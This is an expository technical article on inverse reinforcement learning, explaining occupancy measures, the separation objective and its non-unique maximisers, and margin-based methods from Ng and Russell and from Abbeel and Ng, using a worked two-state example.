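# Inverse reinforcement learning as fitting a cost function that separates the expert from other policies

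## Costs, policies and what an expert's behaviour looks like

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour, by looking for a cost function that accounts for that behaviour. A cost function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a cost function and looks for behaviour that keeps the total cost low. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, though it may be a commuter or an animal and need not be especially skilled. Most papers use rewards, which the agent maximises, instead of costs. A reward is a cost with its sign flipped, so results about one also apply to the other.

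A cost function that is equally low for the expert and every other policy does not account for the expert's behaviour. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the method it adopts as a search for a cost function that is low for the expert and high for other policies. This comparison between the expert and other policies is central to inverse reinforcement learning.

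People learn cost functions from experts because it is often easier to do a task than to write down what counts as doing it well. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that even putting a peg in a hole, with camera images as input, needs a non-trivial reward function. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe a project in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from flight data, then used those preferences to train a helicopter. They also argue that if the noise in the environment changes, the learned cost function still applies, while a copied policy may be useless. Ho and Ermon question whether learning a cost function is worth the computation when the aim is only to imitate, since it does not directly specify how the learner should act.

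The problem predates the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy under the given constraints of a control problem, and found methods for some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the "Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory", which is to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with one control variable and a quadratic loss. In that setting, a stable control law is optimal exactly when its return difference (one plus the gain around the feedback loop) has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies, so some stable control laws are not optimal for any quadratic loss. Russell (1998) introduced IRL to machine learning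 in the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set the problem in Markov decision processes, the model that most later work uses. They characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and their main concern was already how large that set is.

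### The forward problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the world in which the expert acts. At each time step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and picks an action. The environment then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state s and action a. A distribution p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. Taking action a in state s costs c(s,a). Costs t steps in the future are multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

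A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its expected discounted cost is

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The forward problem is to find, for a known c, a policy that makes this number as small as possible. The classic route goes through the lowest achievable cost from each state, V(s), which satisfies the Bellman equation

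$$V(s) = \min_a \left[c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\right].$$

The best one can do from s is to take one action, incur its cost, and then do the best one can from the state it leads to.

A world with two states, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other. Nothing is random, the agent starts in A, and the discount factor is 1/2. A cost function is a list of four numbers, in the order (A stay, A move, B stay, B move).

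Under the cost (1, 1, 0, 1), every action costs 1 except staying in B, which costs 0. The agent can therefore stay in B for ever at no cost, so V(B) = 0. From A, moving costs 1 and nothing afterwards, while staying costs 1 and leaves the agent with the same choice again. The lowest-cost policy moves in A and stays in B, for a total of 1 starting from A. If the cost of moving rises to 3 in both states, leaving A costs 3, while staying there for ever costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the lowest-cost policy stays in both states.

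In the inverse problem, those four costs are unknown. An observer sees an agent, the expert, move from A to B and then stay in B, and has to work out what the costs might have been.

### Counting visits

Expected cost is an awkward function of the policy. Changing the action probabilities in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others, so the effects multiply through time. Researchers therefore describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

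$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The expert in the example takes "A move" once, at time 0, with weight 1. From time 1 on it takes "B stay" at every step, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Its occupancy is therefore (0, 1, 1, 0). The entries of any occupancy measure sum to 1/(1 − γ), here 2, because the agent takes exactly one action at each step. Some papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), multiply by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1, which would halve every entry here.

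The gain is that expected cost becomes a plain weighted sum. Grouping the terms of J by state and action instead of by time gives

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

For the expert and the cost (1, 1, 0, 1), this is 0·1 + 1·1 + 1·0 + 0·1 = 1, as before. The dynamics affect this sum only through ρ, and the cost enters only as a list of weights on the entries of ρ.

The same step works when nobody could list a cost for every state and action. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) assume that the unknown reward is a weighted combination of a few known functions, which in their driving simulator score collisions, speed and leaving the road. A policy's total reward is then the same weighted combination of its totals on each function. If there is one indicator function for each state-action pair, those totals are the occupancy measure.

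Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy of some policy, because an agent can only act in a state that it has reached. Visits to s come from starting there or from arriving there one step after some other action, and the extra step costs a factor of γ. This gives one linear equation for each state, the flow constraint:

$$p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{a'} \rho(s',a')\,P(s|s',a') = \sum_a \rho(s,a).$$

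Syed and colleagues prove that these equations, together with ρ ≥ 0, are also sufficient. Given any ρ that satisfies them, define a policy by

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}.$$

Both ρ and the true occupancy of this policy solve the same system of linear equations, one for each state-action pair. The system has only one solution, because the difference between any two solutions would have to equal itself after being carried forward one step and shrunk by the factor γ, and only zero can do that. So ρ is the occupancy of the policy. Minimising over all policies, which is awkward to do directly, can therefore be written as a linear programme in ρ.

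Policies with memory add nothing to the set. As *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) sets out, for any policy that chooses actions based on the whole history, there is a policy with the same occupancy that uses only the current state, perhaps with randomisation. The two policies therefore have the same expected cost under every c.

The formula that recovers a policy from its occupancy divides by the total occupancy of the state, so it is undefined for a state that the agent never visits, where that total is zero. Ho and Ermon write that the recovered policy is the only one with the given occupancy, but this is true only when the agent reaches every state. In the two-state world, an agent that always stays in A has occupancy (2, 0, 0, 0) whatever it would have done in B. A policy that would stay in B and a policy that would move from B are different,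 but they have the same occupancy if both always stay in A. The example's expert visits both states, so its occupancy does determine its policy.

### The feasible set as a triangle

Write the four entries of an occupancy in the two-state world as x₁ (A stay), x₂ (A move), x₃ (B stay) and x₄ (B move). An agent arrives in A by staying there or by moving out of B, and arrives in B by moving out of A or by staying. The flow constraints are therefore

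$$x_1 + x_2 = 1 + \tfrac12(x_1 + x_4), \qquad x_3 + x_4 = \tfrac12(x_2 + x_3).$$

Two equations in four unknowns leave two numbers free. The convenient ones to keep are x₁ and x₄, since these count the occasions on which an agent does something the expert would not. Solving for the others gives

$$x_2 = 1 - \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_4, \qquad x_3 = 1 - \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac32 x_4.$$

No entry may be negative. For x₃ that means x₁ + 3x₄ ≤ 2, and x₂ is then also non-negative. Together with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₄ ≥ 0, this inequality defines a triangle.

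The corner x₁ = x₄ = 0 is the expert, (0, 1, 1, 0). The corner x₁ = 2, x₄ = 0 is the agent that always stays in A, (2, 0, 0, 0). The remaining corner, x₁ = 0, x₄ = 2/3, is the agent that moves every time, (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3). It takes "A move" at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, with weights 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and "B move" in between, with weights that sum to 2/3.

For any finite MDP, the feasible occupancies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a proof that its corners are exactly the occupancies of deterministic policies, those that never randomise. The two-state world has four deterministic policies but only three corners, because the two policies that stay in A have the same occupancy. A weighted sum of occupancies always reaches its minimum over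 the polytope at some corner, so for any cost (c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄) we can solve the forward problem here by comparing three numbers: c₂ + c₃ for the expert, 2c₁ for always staying in A, and (4c₂ + 2c₄)/3 for always moving.

Points between the corners also correspond to policies. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start and then either copies the expert forever or stays in A forever. Its occupancy is the midpoint of the two corners, (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0). The recovery formula turns this into a policy that stays in A with probability 2/3. An agent that tossed a fresh coin on every visit to A would leave A sooner on average, giving an occupancy of (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0). Averaging occupancies averages the cost, but averaging the policies' action probabilities does not. Syed and colleagues use this to replace a random choice among whole policies with a single policy of equal value.

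### An expert that slips

The behaviour of real demonstrators does not lie exactly at a corner. Gleave and Toyer note that humans frequently deviate from optimal behaviour in complex tasks. The approach in their primer, which credits a policy for its causal entropy (roughly, the randomness of its choices), treats these deviations as random mistakes. The example therefore also includes a noisy expert, which takes the expert's action with probability 0.9 in each state and the other action with probability 0.1.

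Whichever state the noisy expert is in, it has a 0.1 chance of being in A at the next step, since it gets there only by slipping. Total occupancy is 2, so A's occupancy is 1 from the start plus ½ · 0.1 · 2 = 0.1 from later arrivals, or 1.1 in all, and B's is the remaining 0.9. In each state, 0.1 of the occupancy goes to the slip and 0.9 to the intended action, which gives (0.11, 0.99, 0.81, 0.09).

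| Policy | A stay | A move | B stay | B move | Expected cost under (1, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always stay in A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always move | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Noisy expert | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.19 |

The noisy expert's occupancy lies strictly inside the triangle. A crowd in which 81% follow the expert's policy without error, 5.5% stay in A forever and 13.5% move at every step would have the same occupancy. We therefore cannot use occupancies alone to distinguish one agent that occasionally slips from a mix of agents that never slip, although we could use individual trajectories to do so.

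An observer usually has only trajectories. The standard estimate adds up the discounted terms along each recorded trajectory and averages over trajectories. Syed and colleagues use it for the totals on their known functions; applied to the indicator functions, it estimates the occupancy itself. Suppose the noisy expert moves out of A, stays in B twice, moves back and then moves out of A again. Those five steps have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the estimate from this one record is (0, 1.0625, 0.75, 0.125). Cutting the record off at five steps drops only 0.0625 of the total of 2. The entry for staying in A is zero, although the true figure is 0.11, because the expert did not make that mistake in the recorded steps.

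## The separation objective and why it picks no single cost

To search for a cost that is low for the expert and high for other policies, we need a score for each candidate cost. The simplest score compares the expert with the best that any policy could do under the same cost:

$$F(c) = \min_{\pi} J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_E).$$

Here π_E is the expert's policy and F is the separation objective. The aim is to choose the cost function c that maximizes F. The objective in Ho and Ermon also includes a term that rewards each policy for its causal entropy, and without that term it reduces to F.

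The first term is the answer to the forward problem, the lowest expected cost that any feasible policy achieves under c. The second is the expert's expected cost under the same c. If the best policy costs 2 and the expert costs 3, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the expert would be 1 above the optimum if c were its true cost.

The minimum is taken inside the maximum because the best policy changes with the cost. Suppose we instead compared the expert with one fixed rival, the agent that always stays in A. The cost (1, 0, 0, −10) does well on that comparison, giving the expert a total of 0 and the rival a total of 2. But an agent that moves at every step incurs the −10 cost each time it leaves B and gets a total of −20/3, so an agent minimising this cost would not behave like the expert. Minimising over all policies, separately for each cost, gives this cost a score of −20/3.

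### Why the maximum is zero

The expert carries out its policy in the environment, so the policy is feasible and the minimum includes it. The minimum therefore cannot exceed the expert's own cost, and F(c) ≤ 0 for every c. F(c) equals 0 exactly when no feasible policy has a lower cost than the expert's, meaning the expert is optimal under c. The zero cost function satisfies this condition because it gives every policy the same cost. So the maximum of F is 0, and it is attained by exactly those costs under which the expert is optimal.

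Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, prove this for any convex class of cost functions that contains at least one cost under which the expert is optimal. If the class contains no such cost, its best score is negative. They note that, without a further criterion, a method finds an arbitrary member of the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses the negative of the same quantity to measure how far a demonstrator falls short of optimal. It warns that a solver may return a constant reward, depending on how the solver breaks ties.

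Five costs in the two-state world show how little the score distinguishes. Only the three corner policies matter for the minimum.

| Cost | Expert | Always stay in A | Always move | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 0, 10) | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 0, 3) | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 |

Under (1, 1, 0, 1), each rival corner costs 1 more than the expert, and under ten times that cost, each costs 10 more. Neither scores better than the zero cost. When the expert is optimal, the minimum is the expert's own cost, so the two terms cancel however much more the rivals cost. F therefore rules out only the costs under which some rival beats the expert.

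A score just below zero is also weak evidence that the expert is close to optimal, unless something else fixes the size of the costs. Multiplying a cost by a positive number k multiplies F by k, so (1, 3, 0, 3) scores −1 and (0.001, 0.003, 0, 0.003) scores −0.001, although the expert is no closer to optimal under the second cost.

### The costs that make the expert optimal

In the two-state world, we can read the whole set of maximisers off the corners of the triangle. The expert's total is c₂ + c₃. It must not exceed 2c₁, the total for always staying in A, or (4c₂ + 2c₄)/3, the total for always moving. Clearing the fraction gives

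$$2c_1 \ge c_2 + c_3, \qquad c_2 + 2c_4 \ge 3c_3.$$

Many choices of the four costs satisfy both inequalities. If we drew the costs independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, about 28.5% of draws would do so.

The condition with which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises this set, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* states it, concerns rewards R(s) that depend only on the state and an expert that always takes an action called a₁. (Relabelling the actions separately in each state lets a₁ stand for whatever the expert does there.) The expert is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

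$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Row s of the matrix P_a gives the probabilities of the next states after taking action a in state s, and ⪰ 0 means every entry is at least zero.

The proof starts from the expert's total reward from each state, V, which satisfies V = R + γP_{a₁}V, so V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R. By the Bellman equation, a₁ is a best action in every state exactly when R + γP_{a₁}V ⪰ R + γP_aV for every other action a. The immediate reward does not depend on the action, so it cancels and leaves P_{a₁}V ⪰ P_aV. Oh spells out this step in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Substituting for V gives the condition (P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ⪰ 0. This means that one step of the expert's action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as one step of any other action.

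For costs that depend only on the state, the sign flips:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} c \preceq 0.$$

In the two-state world, a₁ leads to B and the alternative action leads to A. If being in A costs a and being in B costs b, the expert's total cost is a + b from A and 2b from B. The condition becomes 2b − (a + b) ≤ 0, or b ≤ a. From the expert's behaviour, the observer learns only that being in B costs no more than being in A.

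When costs also depend on the action, the immediate costs no longer cancel. Write c_E for the list of costs of the expert's own actions, one per state, and c_a for the costs of the alternative. The expert's total is then V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹c_E, and the condition is

$$c_a + \gamma P_a V \succeq V.$$

Taking the other action once and then returning to the expert's policy must never have a lower cost than following that policy throughout. This condition is c₁ + ½(c₂ + c₃) ≥ c₂ + c₃ in state A and c₄ + ½(c₂ + c₃) ≥ 2c₃ in state B, the same two inequalities as before.

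The agreement depends on the expert visiting both states. The matrix condition requires the expert to act optimally in every state, while F depends only on the total cost from the starting distribution. Take an expert that stays in A forever and would also stay in B if it reached B. Under the cost (0, 1, 5, 0), its total is 0 and no policy does better, so F = 0. The matrix condition fails, because in B the expert would incur a cost of 5 at every step when it could leave at zero cost. Junca and Leiva avoid the discrepancy by assuming that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

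### How much the behaviour leaves open

Junca and Leiva also describe the set in a way that works for experts that randomise, as do Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*. Take any function u that assigns a number to each state, and define the slack of an action as

$$w(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,u(s') - u(s).$$

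The expert is optimal under c if and only if some u makes the slack non-negative everywhere and zero for every action the expert takes in the states it visits. If any u meets these conditions, so does V, the lowest achievable cost from each state. With u = V, the slack is the extra cost of taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards.

The reason this works is that the flow constraint makes the terms in u add up to the same number for every policy. A policy's expected cost is therefore that number plus the sum of its occupancies multiplied by the slacks. If the expert's actions have zero slack and no slack is negative, no policy can undercut the expert, and each rival's gap is

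$$J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_E) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,w(s,a).$$

Under the cost (1, 1, 0, 1), V is 1 in A and 0 in B, so the slacks are (1/2, 0, 0, 3/2). Always staying in A has an occupancy of 2 on the first entry, so its gap is 2 · 1/2 = 1. Always moving has an occupancy of 2/3 on the last entry, so its gap is 2/3 · 3/2 = 1. Both gaps match the table.

We can also use the formula in the other direction to produce costs. Choose any u, choose any non-negative slacks for the actions the expert avoids, set the expert's slacks to zero, and solve for c. Every cost built this way makes the expert optimal. In the two-state world that means two free numbers for u and two for the slacks, which is as many as there are costs. The expert's behaviour thus fixes none of the four costs, and its only contribution is that two slacks cannot be negative. (Changing u alone alters the costs but leaves every gap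 as it was, a change known as potential shaping.)

Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the set of costs that make the expert optimal is a closed convex cone, even when states and actions are continuous. So if two costs are in the set, their sum is too, and so is any positive multiple of either. Any constant cost is also in the set, because every policy's occupancies add up to the same total. For the same reason, adding a constant to a cost doesn't change how policies compare.

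Simple normalisations remove only some of these solutions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward but not a positive constant reward. Kamoutsi and colleagues require the slacks to sum to 1 (an integral, in their continuous setting) and show that this excludes every constant cost. But it does not exclude costs under which the expert only ties with some rivals. With u = 0, the cost (1, 0, 0, 0) has slacks (1, 0, 0, 0), which sum to 1, yet the expert and the agent that always moves both have a total cost of 0.

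All of this assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy and the environment exactly, so more demonstrations would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

### Optimal, uniquely optimal, and better by a stated amount

Ho and Ermon write that researchers traditionally define IRL as finding a cost under which the expert is *uniquely* optimal. Another definition requires the expert to outperform other policies by a stated amount. Kamoutsi and colleagues, like Junca and Leiva, require only that the expert be optimal, which is all the separation objective enforces.

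The cost (5, 0, 0, 0) makes the expert optimal but not uniquely so. It makes staying in A expensive and everything else free, so it accounts for the expert's leaving A but not for its remaining in B. An agent that minimised this cost could just as well go back and forth forever. For the expert to be the only optimal policy in the two-state world, both inequalities must be strict:

$$2c_1 > c_2 + c_3, \qquad c_2 + 2c_4 > 3c_3.$$

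The costs (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1) both satisfy them, while every constant cost, including zero, fails. If the expert never visits some states, F can support at most a unique optimal occupancy, because policies that differ only in those states have the same total cost.

No cost function can make the expert better than every other policy by a fixed positive amount, because some policies are almost the same as the expert. Requiring only that the expert be the unique best policy avoids this difficulty. Consider a policy that takes the expert's action in each state except for a slip with probability q. Under (1, 1, 0, 1), its gap is 2q − q², which is 0.19 for q = 0.1 (the excess of the noisy expert in the earlier table) and 0.0199 for q = 0.01. As q shrinks, the gap goes to zero. For the same reason, leaving the expert out of the minimum in F would not raise the maximum above zero.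 Requiring a margin makes sense only if it applies to a limited set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, or if the margin shrinks as the other policy gets closer to the expert.

Scaling a cost also scales the expert's lead over other policies. The expert beats both rival corners by 0.1 under (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1), and by 1 under (1, 1, 0, 1), which is the same cost multiplied by 10. Any cost that makes the expert the only optimal policy can therefore meet any required gap at the other corners, given a large enough multiplier. Requiring a minimum gap narrows the choice only when combined with a limit on the size of the costs. Ng and Russell's linear programme, which seeks the largest difference from the next-best action, includes such a limit.

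### An expert that randomises

Many costs maximise the objective when the expert is at a corner of the feasible set. When the expert is in the interior, like the noisy expert of the two-state world, the only maximisers are useless costs that make every policy optimal. Expected cost is a weighted sum of occupancies, so if it varied across the triangle, moving in some direction from the noisy expert's position would lower it, and the expert would not be optimal.

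Both inequalities then become equations, 2c₁ = c₂ + c₃ and c₂ + 2c₄ = 3c₃. Some solutions do not look trivial. For example, the cost (1, 3, −1, −3) has four different entries, but it gives the same total of 2 to the expert, the agent that stays in A, the agent that always moves and the noisy expert.

The cost (1, 1, 0, 1), which the noisy expert may well have been trying to minimise, scores 1 − 1.19 = −0.19, so the bare objective ranks it below the zero cost. An occasional mistake is enough to cause this if the expert sometimes takes each action in each state.

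Junca and Leiva look for the cost closest to a prior guess among those that make the expert optimal, and they state that this problem has no solution when the expert is suboptimal. That is true only if the class of allowed costs excludes the zero cost and all others under which every policy ties. If the only restriction is that each entry lie between −1 and 1, those costs are allowed and a solution always exists. For the noisy expert, it would be a cost under which all policies are equally good, which is no more useful than having no solution. Their remedy is to penalise the expert's shortfall instead of requiring exact optimality.

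### Targets that no policy can reach

The zero maximum depends on the expert's occupancy being feasible. An observer may record a target occupancy that no policy produces, for example by starting only after the expert has reached B. The data would then show an agent that stays in B from the first step, with occupancy (0, 0, 2, 0). This target violates the flow constraint, because every agent in the two-state world starts in A and its first action must add 1 to the sum of the first two entries.

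Under the cost (1, 1, −1, 1), the target's total is −2. Among the feasible corners, the expert's total is 0, and always staying in A and always moving each total 2. With the target in place of the expert in the second term, F = 0 − (−2) = 2, which is above the supposed maximum. Multiplying the cost by k gives F = 2k, so F grows without limit as k increases and no cost function maximizes it.

This happens for every infeasible target. The feasible occupancies form a closed, bounded and convex set. Let t be a target outside it, let p be the point of the set closest to t, and take the cost c = p − t. If some feasible ρ had a lower total than p under this cost, moving a little way from p towards ρ would bring us closer to t while staying inside the set, which contradicts the choice of p. So p has the lowest total of any feasible point, and

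$$F(c) = c\cdot p - c\cdot t = \lVert p - t \rVert^2 > 0.$$

The points with the same total as p form a flat surface, or hyperplane, with the feasible set on one side and the target strictly on the other. For the target (0, 0, 2, 0), the closest feasible point is the expert's occupancy, (0, 1, 1, 0). The construction gives the cost (0, 1, −1, 0), with a score of 2. Scaling up this cost makes the score as large as we like.

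No hyperplane can strictly separate a point from a set that contains it, which is another way to see why F never exceeds zero for a real expert. The least upper bound of F over all cost functions is zero if the target is feasible and infinity if it is not. It therefore depends only on whether some policy could have produced the target, not on what the expert prefers.

Infeasible targets are easy to produce by accident. The estimate from the noisy expert's five-step record sums to 1.9375 instead of 2, because the recording stopped early. A constant cost of k therefore scores (2 − 1.9375)k = 0.0625k, so an optimiser could raise the score without limit by increasing k, even though a constant cost treats all policies alike. Longer recordings shrink the shortfall, but any that remains still makes the objective unbounded. When transitions are random, even complete records usually violate the flow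 constraint slightly, because the observed frequencies of the next states differ from their true probabilities.

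## Requiring the expert to win by a margin

Many costs make the expert optimal, and the earliest way to choose among them was to take the one under which other policies lose by most. For a finite list of rival policies π₁, …, πₙ, the rule is

$$\max_{\lVert c\rVert \le 1}\ \min_j\ \left[J_c(\pi_j) - J_c(\pi_E)\right].$$

The inner minimum is the margin, the smallest gap between the expert and any rival. Gaps scale with the cost, so the rule needs a bound on c. They also shrink toward zero as a rival approaches the expert, so the rule needs a limited list of rivals. In a finite MDP, the natural list is the corners of the feasible set other than the expert's own.

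### The bound helps to choose the cost

The two rival corners in the two-state world are always staying in A, which has a gap of 2c₁ − c₂ − c₃, and always moving, which has a gap of (c₂ − 3c₃ + 2c₄)/3.

Suppose first that each of the four costs must lie between −1 and 1. The second gap is then at most 2, and it equals 2 only when c₂ = 1, c₃ = −1 and c₄ = 1. With those values the first gap is 2c₁, which is also 2 when c₁ = 1. The best cost is therefore (1, 1, −1, 1), and both rivals lose by 2.

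Suppose instead that the squares of the four costs must sum to at most 1. The best cost is then (2, 1, −7, 4)/√70, which gives both rivals a gap of √70/7, or about 1.195. To see why no cost c does better, note that each gap is the dot product of c with the rival's occupancy minus the expert's. This difference is (2, −1, −1, 0) for always staying and (0, 1/3, −1, 2/3) for always moving. The smaller gap can't exceed a weighted average of the two. With weights 1/7 and 6/7, that average is c·p, where p = (2, 1, −7, 4)/7. Because c has length at most 1, c·p can't exceed the length of p, which is √70/7.

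The expert behaved identically in the two calculations, so the difference between the answers comes entirely from the bound. Under the first cost, staying in A for one step costs the same as leaving, and under the second it costs twice as much. This difference doesn't affect how policies compare in this environment, because a policy that stays in A x₁ times and moves out of B x₄ times has a gap of x₁ + 3x₄ under the first cost and about 0.6 times that under the second. The difference would matter if the door out of A were locked, so that an attempt to move had its usual cost but left the agent in A. Trying the door forever would then cost the same as sitting still under the first cost, but half as much as sitting still under the second.

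### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell measured the expert's lead one action at a time instead of one policy at a time. The Gradient describes their objective as maximising the difference between the best action and the next best, with a bound on the rewards and a penalty on their total size. For costs that depend only on the state, and with a₁ again standing for the expert's action, the programme is

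$$\max_c\ \sum_s \min_{a\neq a_1}\left[(P_a - P_{a_1})(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}c\right]_s - \lambda\sum_s |c(s)|,$$

where every |c(s)| is at most some c_max and every bracket must be at least zero, which is the condition for the expert to be optimal. The programme is linear because we can replace each minimum by a new variable that is no larger than any of the brackets, and each absolute value by a variable that is no smaller than c(s) or −c(s).

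Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add up the differences over all the other actions instead of using only the difference from the next best action. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two actions, but with more, a large lead over one terrible action can make up for having no lead over a good one.

This L1 penalty pushes costs to exactly zero in most states. To illustrate this in the two-state world, we let costs depend on the action and replace the brackets with the slacks of the two actions that the expert avoids. The slacks add up to c₁ − 2c₃ + c₄. This sum doesn't include c₂, the cost of leaving A, so with no penalty and a bound of 1, any c₂ between −1 and 1 is equally good. A λ between 0 and 1 makes c₂ zero, giving (1, 0, −1, 1). When λ is between 1 and 2, the answer is (0, 0, −1, 0), which only rewards staying in B. When λ is above 2, all the costs are zero.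 Someone might prefer (0, 0, −1, 0) as the simplest explanation of why an agent goes to B and stays there, but it depends on the choice of λ, and nothing in the expert's behaviour indicates what λ should be.

Ng and Russell proposed building a list of rival policies when the observer has only sampled trajectories. Each round finds the reward that best separates the expert from the policies on the list, then adds the optimal policy for that reward. The Brown slides call this not very practical, but an important first step.

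### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the growing list into an algorithm with a guarantee. They assume that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, each between 0 and 1, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In terms of costs, c(s) = w·φ(s). A policy's feature expectations are its discounted totals on the features,

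$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right],$$

so its expected cost is w·μ(π). Their method extends to features of actions, so μ(π) can again be the occupancy measure itself.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the weights w, of Euclidean length at most 1, that maximise t subject to w·μ(π_j) ≥ w·μ_E + t for every policy π_j found so far, where μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations.
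2. If t ≤ ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the lowest-cost policy for w and add it to the list.

The first step is the Euclidean margin calculation from the two-state world. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses the same calculation to find the widest gap between two sets of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that replaces this step with a projection.

The search ends when separation fails. At that point, for every allowed w, some policy on the list costs at most ε more than the expert. Which policy that is depends on w, so the designer can look through the list and pick one. The alternative is to mix them. The largest achievable t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the listed policies, so some mixture π̃ has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Then, for the true weights w*,

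$$|w^*\!\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w^*\!\cdot\mu_E| \le \lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* presents the procedure as a game between a judge and an imitator. Either the judge has a linear test that the imitator can't pass, or the imitator has a mixture of strategies that the judge can't tell from the original.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after at most

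$$O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds, because each round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor for as long as it exceeds ε. To get within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations. These figures are cautious. One of their tests used a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99. For an error of 5% of the largest possible total and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 400,000 demonstrations. In the experiments, a few were enough to approach the expert's performance.

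Abbeel and Ng say plainly that the guarantee covers the policy and not the cost. In the two-state world, two runs that differ only in an arbitrary starting policy both imitate the expert perfectly but return costs that rank the rival policies in opposite orders. If the algorithm starts with the policy that always stays in A, that policy is the only rival, and the first step returns a cost proportional to (2, −1, −1, 0). The expert is optimal under this cost, so the expert's own policy joins the list, t falls to zero and the search ends. If the algorithm starts with the policy that always moves, the cost is proportional to (0, 1, −3, 2) and the search ends the same way. Under the first cost, always staying is nine times as far behind the expert as always moving is, while under the second, always moving is more than twice as far behind as always staying.

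Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows traces of the same thing. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many other cars as possible. Judged qualitatively, the algorithm reproduced every style. Abbeel and Ng remark that the learned weights generally make intuitive sense, and most of them do. For example, collisions carry a negative reward for the careful driver and a positive one for the reckless driver. But in the fifth style, the driver never left the middle lane, and the learned reward was −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The demonstration offers no evidence for preferring left over right.

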